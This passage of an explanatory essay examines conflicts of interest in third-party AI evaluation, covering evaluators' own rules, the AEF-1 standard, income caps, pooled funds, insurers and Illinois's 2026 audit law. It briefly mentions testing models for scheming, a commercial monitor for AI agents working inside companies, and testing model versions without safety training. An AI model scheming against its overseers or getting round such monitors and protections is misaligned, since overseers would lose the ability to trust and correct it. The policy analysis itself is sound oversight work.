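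This depends on clients learning from their mistakes. In Cain's experiment, participants learned the jars' true values in the last three of six rounds, but the estimators did no better. Loewenstein and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people can learn how to respond to disclosure after many rounds of feedback. Watcher's customers may get that much feedback within weeks, but people who rely on verdicts about scheming rarely get any. Good experience with Watcher is therefore a reason to trust Apollo's engineering, but a weaker reason to trust its judgement of a new model.

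Sales could also give an evaluator more freedom. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but gives only partial credit for a provider's free computing because the provider can withdraw it. By that standard, an evaluator with several hundred banks as customers might have more control over its work than a non-profit that relies on developers' free tokens.

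Researchers with no product to sell can also have conflicts of interest, and the lack of a product makes these conflicts easy to overlook. Barrios and colleagues cite one study showing that government-funded research found larger economic benefits from government spending, and another showing that central banks' own researchers reported larger effects from the banks' bond-buying.

Conflicts of interest are easier to miss when researchers do not disclose their funders, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the norms for disclosing industry money in technology research lenient. Apollo's website shows that it sells a monitor. But many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems for a non-profit had no way of knowing that its client was OpenAI.

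## Which rules and payment schemes reduce the conflict?

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so other remedies try to reduce it by limiting what an evaluator may accept or by changing who pays. Evaluators wrote most of the rules they now follow.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Apollo Research refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome. This rules out a bonus for a reassuring report, but Apollo may still hope for another contract. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 per test, and is 90 percent likely to hire Apollo again after a mild report but only 50 percent likely after a harsh one. The harsh report costs Apollo $200,000 in expected income, even though no term in the contract ties pay to the result. If the developer had committed to three years of tests and could not cancel, a harsh report in the first year would not reduce Apollo's income until the contract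 ended.

Apollo also turns down grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, such as OpenAI. Outsiders can partly check this, because Apollo named its investors in January and none of them was an AI developer. But the rule covers only the evaluated organisations. A venture capital fund could still own shares in both Apollo and a developer, and it would lose money on the developer's shares if a harsh report delayed the developer's next model.

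Apollo's recusal rule bars employees with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation. This works well for somebody who still owns shares in a former employer, but it can't deal with an interest common to the whole staff. All salaried staff at Apollo benefit if OpenAI remains a client, and if they all recused themselves, nobody would be left to run the test.

The mission directors, who have a mandate to put the mission first, are meant to guard against a different problem, the gradual drift from safety towards profit. They hold one of the board's three seats, and Apollo has reserved the sixth seat for them if the board grows to six, when they would still hold only a third of the seats. The mandate gives a mission director good grounds for voting against a profitable plan, but the announcement mentions no veto and does not explain who can remove a mission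 director. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards. It would be useful to require a mission director's consent before Apollo sells Watcher to any developer whose models it tests.

For now, Apollo's managers apply its conflict rules and its board supervises the managers. A client that benefited from a breach would have no reason to complain, and readers cannot see the contracts. Still, publishing the rules lets employees and journalists quote them if they discover a breach. A foundation could add a financial penalty by writing the rules into a grant agreement and requiring Apollo to repay the grant if it broke them.

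METR takes no money from AI companies and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but like Apollo it can change its own rules. It tightened its rule on gifts from developers' employees, and could loosen it again if funding ran short.

METR has little reason to take developers' money at the moment. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times the Audacious Project's grant. A strict rule is easier to keep when other donors are generous. Those donors also give METR somebody outside the organisation to answer to, because they could stop giving if they found out that it had begun taking developers' money.

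### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators can protect each other by agreeing on the same terms. Eight organisations, including METR, AVERI, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, forbids payment that depends on results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it also requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their own methods. A report should identify the evaluator, the scope of the test and any limits on access or publication.

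SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies each part. It does not let developers control its research, either organisationally or financially. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if somebody got around those protections. It also discloses which versions it received, so readers would know if a developer had supplied only the protected one and the test had therefore not covered this danger.

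AEF-1 probably does more about pressure from developers than about money. If a developer wants to choose the test methods itself, an evaluator that follows AEF-1 can refuse and point to the standard, and every other member should give the same answer. But the developer can still hire a non-member, and neither Apollo nor Accenture was among the founders.

The standard is permissive about income. The forum's members include METR, which takes no cash from developers, and SecureBio, which sells them licences. Organisations with such different finances would have struggled to agree to ban any one kind of income. If a developer's subscription to an evaluator's monitor were large enough, it would presumably count as financial dependence, and the evaluator would have to disclose it but could keep the money.

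Nobody has the power to punish an evaluator that ignores AEF-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent watchdogs check published assessments against the standard and make the results public. It suggests that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund the watchdogs. Several of those groups also pay evaluators or invest in them, so the watchdogs would need their own conflict-of-interest rules.

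### Caps on income from one client

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage and including staff from Apollo, METR and AVERI, though they did not all endorse every claim. It goes further than AEF-1 on auditors' finances, recommending that an auditor avoid depending on any one client for a material share of its revenue. In other industries, rules usually cap a client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit because the industry has so few developers.

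The arithmetic supports that doubt. An evaluator whose only clients were developers would need at least ten of them to stay within a 10 percent limit, and seven to stay within 15 percent. If it had only five, the 10 percent limit would let it earn at most half its income from them. Raising the limit to 25 percent would let four developers provide all of an evaluator's income, but each could then take away a quarter of it.

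An evaluator could also stay under a cap by earning money elsewhere, and the paper mentions clients other than the few leading developers and work other than auditing. Product sales could therefore make an evaluator more independent. Suppose its only revenue is $2 million from each of five developers, so each provides 20 percent. If it then sells $10 million of monitoring software to banks, each developer's share falls to 10 percent. The benefit shrinks if developers buy the software too. If one of them spent $1 million on it, that developer would provide $3 million of the evaluator's $21 million in revenue, or about 14 percent.

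Revenue can also be a misleading measure of dependence, because a software company may spend nearly everything it earns. Suppose the banks' $10 million leaves a surplus of $500,000 after costs, while each developer's $2 million leaves $400,000. Each developer then provides 10 percent of the evaluator's revenue but 16 percent of its surplus. A cap also doesn't address a vendor's interest in alarming the banks, or free access to unreleased models, which may matter more to the evaluator than any fee.

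### Separating the work and the people

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends strict boundaries between auditing and other work, such as consulting, and restrictions on non-audit services like those in Sarbanes-Oxley. Together with the advice on finding other income, this suggests a rule under which an evaluator could sell its monitor to banks and software firms, but not to any developer whose models it judges.

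Apollo would probably lose little revenue by adopting this rule, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to use Watcher. Apollo would never have to judge a system that its own product protected, and a developer could not punish a harsh report by cancelling a subscription. The rule would not help when Apollo tests a monitor that competes with Watcher. It would also reduce safety, because Apollo would have to choose, for each AI developer, between selling protection against the agents working inside the company and testing the models behind them. Those agents are the ones Hobbhahn worries about most.

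Cooling-off periods address conflicts that come from people's careers rather than the organisation's sales. The paper recommends them for staff who move between a developer and an auditor in either direction. Auditors who must wait before joining a developer are less tempted to please a future employer, and developer staff who must wait before joining an auditor don't have to judge recent colleagues. But *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time at the specialist non-profits and government bodies that test the most capable AI. A two-year wait could remove many of the people best able to do the work.

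The paper therefore suggests that recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. It acknowledges that the official leader might lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. As a partial remedy, it proposes that the leader sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A leader who must sign has more reason to read the evidence, but may still lack the expertise to judge it.

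Cooling-off periods do not address shares that former employees cannot yet sell. The paper also proposes a public register of evaluators' affiliations and shareholdings, which would at least reveal those shares.

### An "auditor of auditors"

Somebody has to check whether evaluators obey these rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditing firms. The new body would write standards, subject to a government's final approval, and inspect evaluators' work. It would withdraw accreditation from evaluators that failed, and could also impose fines or refer serious cases to the authorities. As a private body, it could pay more than a government department and so compete better with developers for staff.

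Inspectors could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an assessment, which would make a false verdict riskier for the evaluator. In the earlier example, where a false verdict saved $2 million of business and had a 1 percent chance of exposure, honesty paid only if the evaluator had more than $200 million of future income at risk. If inspectors repeated one in five assessments and caught half of the false verdicts in that group, the chance of exposure would rise to about 11 percent, and the threshold would fall to a little over $18 million.

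Repeat tests would work no matter who paid the first evaluator, as long as somebody else paid the second. They are harder to interpret in AI than in accounting, because AI evaluators have no agreed standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and inspectors would need that figure before they could interpret a disagreement. If honest evaluators disagreed in a fifth of cases, one disagreement would prove little, but ten in which the first evaluator was always more favourable to its client would be very suspicious.

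The inspectors could also become biased towards the AI industry, the auditors or a government. The paper proposes funding the body from several sources, choosing many board members from outside both industries, and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. These precautions are sensible, but they would make the body harder to create, and it would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists.

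Payment rules and inspections also do little to protect an evaluator who fears a lawsuit or a suspended account. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a safe harbour, which would legally protect good-faith testing by people who follow agreed practices. Developers could promise much of this without waiting for a law. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. A developer would probably find it easy to promise not to sue, but much harder to guarantee a severe critic early access to its next model.

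### Letting developers pay but not choose

Under all of these measures, developers could still choose their own evaluators. MINT Research reports that Brundage, when asked how to finance audits on a large scale, raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would pay, but an independent body would assign the evaluator and, ideally, set the fee.

Suppose the body picks one of five equally qualified evaluators at random for each test. Each evaluator then has a one-in-five chance of getting the developer's next test, whether its last report was mild or harsh. Random selection removes the $200,000 penalty for harshness in the earlier example and prevents the developer from choosing the most favourable evaluator.

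Under random assignment, the developer could still apply pressure by delaying access, arguing for a narrow scope, or buying a monitoring subscription from an evaluator whose report it liked. Random assignment would therefore work much better alongside a ban on evaluators selling products to the developers being tested. It would also need separate lists for different specialities, since a biologist and an expert on scheming cannot do each other's work. Some lists might have only two names, and a developer could then guess whom it needed to please.

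American officials studied a similar scheme for credit raters but left issuers to choose their own raters. *Frontier AI Auditing* found little evidence about how alternative payment models perform, so it recommended more research instead of a particular model and called for progress by the end of 2026. Brundage said he was most confident that having an explicit policy is better than drifting into reliance on the audited companies' money with weak standards, as he thinks financial auditing did.

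### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for changing who pays. They want the leading developers to contribute to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might give 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that would be about $10 million to $50 million a year per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

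The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The forum's own AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed it. The new fund would set standards for assessors, approve their methods, and move them to a different developer after a set period so that they did not grow too close to one company.

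A shared fund would mainly reduce the power that any one developer has over an assessor. Suppose five developers each give $20 million and an assessor receives $5 million from the fund. If one developer leaves in protest at a harsh report and the fund cuts every payment in proportion, the assessor loses $1 million. If that developer had been paying the assessor directly, it could have withdrawn all $5 million.

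This protection fails if the developers want the same thing. All five might prefer assessors who cause few delays, and they could press the fund's managers to choose them. The fund would also be the largest buyer of assessments, so an assessor it dropped might find no other clients. Giving most of the votes on assignments to people with no ties to developers would help, but developers could still threaten to stop paying into the fund.

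A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Illinois's new AI law already makes large developers pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That money pays for the state's work and not for auditors, but a law could extend the charge to cover assessments.

The formula for a levy can create its own bias. Koivula and Tlaie like that a levy set as a share of capital spending would grow automatically with AI development, but it would also shrink if that spending fell. If an assessment persuaded developers to halve their spending on new models, the fund would lose half its income. A levy based on past spending, or a fixed sum set for several years, would reduce the incentive to avoid findings that lower spending.

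### Insurers, governments and customers

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls insurers natural employers of auditors because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. If an insurer charged too little because an evaluator was lenient, the insurer would bear the loss. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, though the reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it.

An inspector that also insures what it inspects has a strong reason to inspect well, because it pays for failures. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the German safety inspection bodies known as TÜVs.

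But a boiler explosion is a local accident, whereas an AI failure could cause losses in many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie accept that this makes AI harder to insure, and argue that liability laws must first make clear who pays for the harm. Policy limits also weaken an insurer's interest in preventing the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one cost the insurer the same. The insurer would therefore want good tests for common, moderate losses, such as deleted databases, and would have less reason to pay for research on scheming. Insurers also compete for developers' business, and an insurer with less demanding evaluators might win more of it.

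A government bears more of the damage from a catastrophe, and it can require a test instead of asking for one. But its biases are political, because ministers may want a domestic company to succeed or an unpopular one to fail. A new government can also cut the budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a power to appoint board members from several countries for its oversight body, and the same power would also help an international fund for evaluations.

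The paper also suggests charging companies that use AI in sensitive or regulated work. A hospital, for example, has a direct interest in whether a model gives safe advice. But each hospital would prefer that another paid for the test, just as investors preferred to use credit ratings that others had paid for. Hospitals would also be unlikely to pay to test models that a developer uses only internally.

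Since each payer neglects something different, a mixture of payers may be safer than any one of them. A levy could cover the yearly assessment of every large developer, insurers could pay for tests of ordinary failures, and foundations could fund work on dangers that no customer would pay to study. An evaluator with all three kinds of income would be harder to pressure, although the organisation that assigned the tests would still need protection from developers.

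### What the law requires in late 2026

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of the leading AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, applies the requirement to companies that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The table compares it with the most similar rules elsewhere.

| Place | Outside assessment | Rule on the assessor's independence |
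| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Yearly audit of large developers, from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and no payment may depend on the result |
| California and New York | No audit; large developers describe how they use outside assessors | No audit, so no rule for auditors |
| European Union | Independent outside evaluation for companies that sign the code of practice, if they can find qualified evaluators | Evaluators must be independent, with adequate access, information and time |

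In Illinois, the auditor's report must also explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, disclose any conflicts its staff have, and include the lead auditor's signature. These rules closely resemble AEF-1 and parts of *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins mention no cooling-off period and no limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer.

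The law's effect on product sales depends on what counts as a "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and similar stakes, a developer could subscribe to an auditor's monitor and still hire that auditor, but it could not if the term also covers a large commercial relationship. The broader reading would better protect independence, but it is less certain because the law expressly allows a developer to pay its auditor for services.

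The audit examines only whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own published safety plan, and whether its internal controls are adequate. A developer could therefore receive a good report for following a weak plan. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Few such standards exist for AI, so AEF-1, which evaluators wrote for themselves, might gain some legal weight.

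Enforcement is the weakest part. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audit requirement covers. Developers must publish the audit report and send it to the state, but they may redact it first. They must keep the full version for as long as they use the model and for five years afterwards, yet DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. *Frontier AI Auditing* had recommended giving regulators the full report in some cases. Without that version, the attorney general may struggle to tell whether an auditor was too lenient.

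The delay until 2028 gives evaluators about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of suitable auditors, because accountants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Apollo refuses investment from developers, which would help it qualify, but if it also sold Watcher to a developer, a court might have to decide whether it still qualified.

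Signing the European code is voluntary, although companies that sign are presumed to comply with the European Union's AI Act. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. A signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator may be excused from using one, so a company could try to dismiss every demanding evaluator as unqualified. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that much harder.

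The United States has no federal audit requirement. DLA Piper cites the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, as a sign that independent audits are under consideration elsewhere. A federal law could also affect Illinois, where developers may comply with federal rules instead of the state's if the state's emergency management agency has designated the federal rules as substantially equivalent. If Congress required audits but let auditors own shares in the developers they audited, the agency would have to decide whether the federal rules qualified as substantially equivalent.
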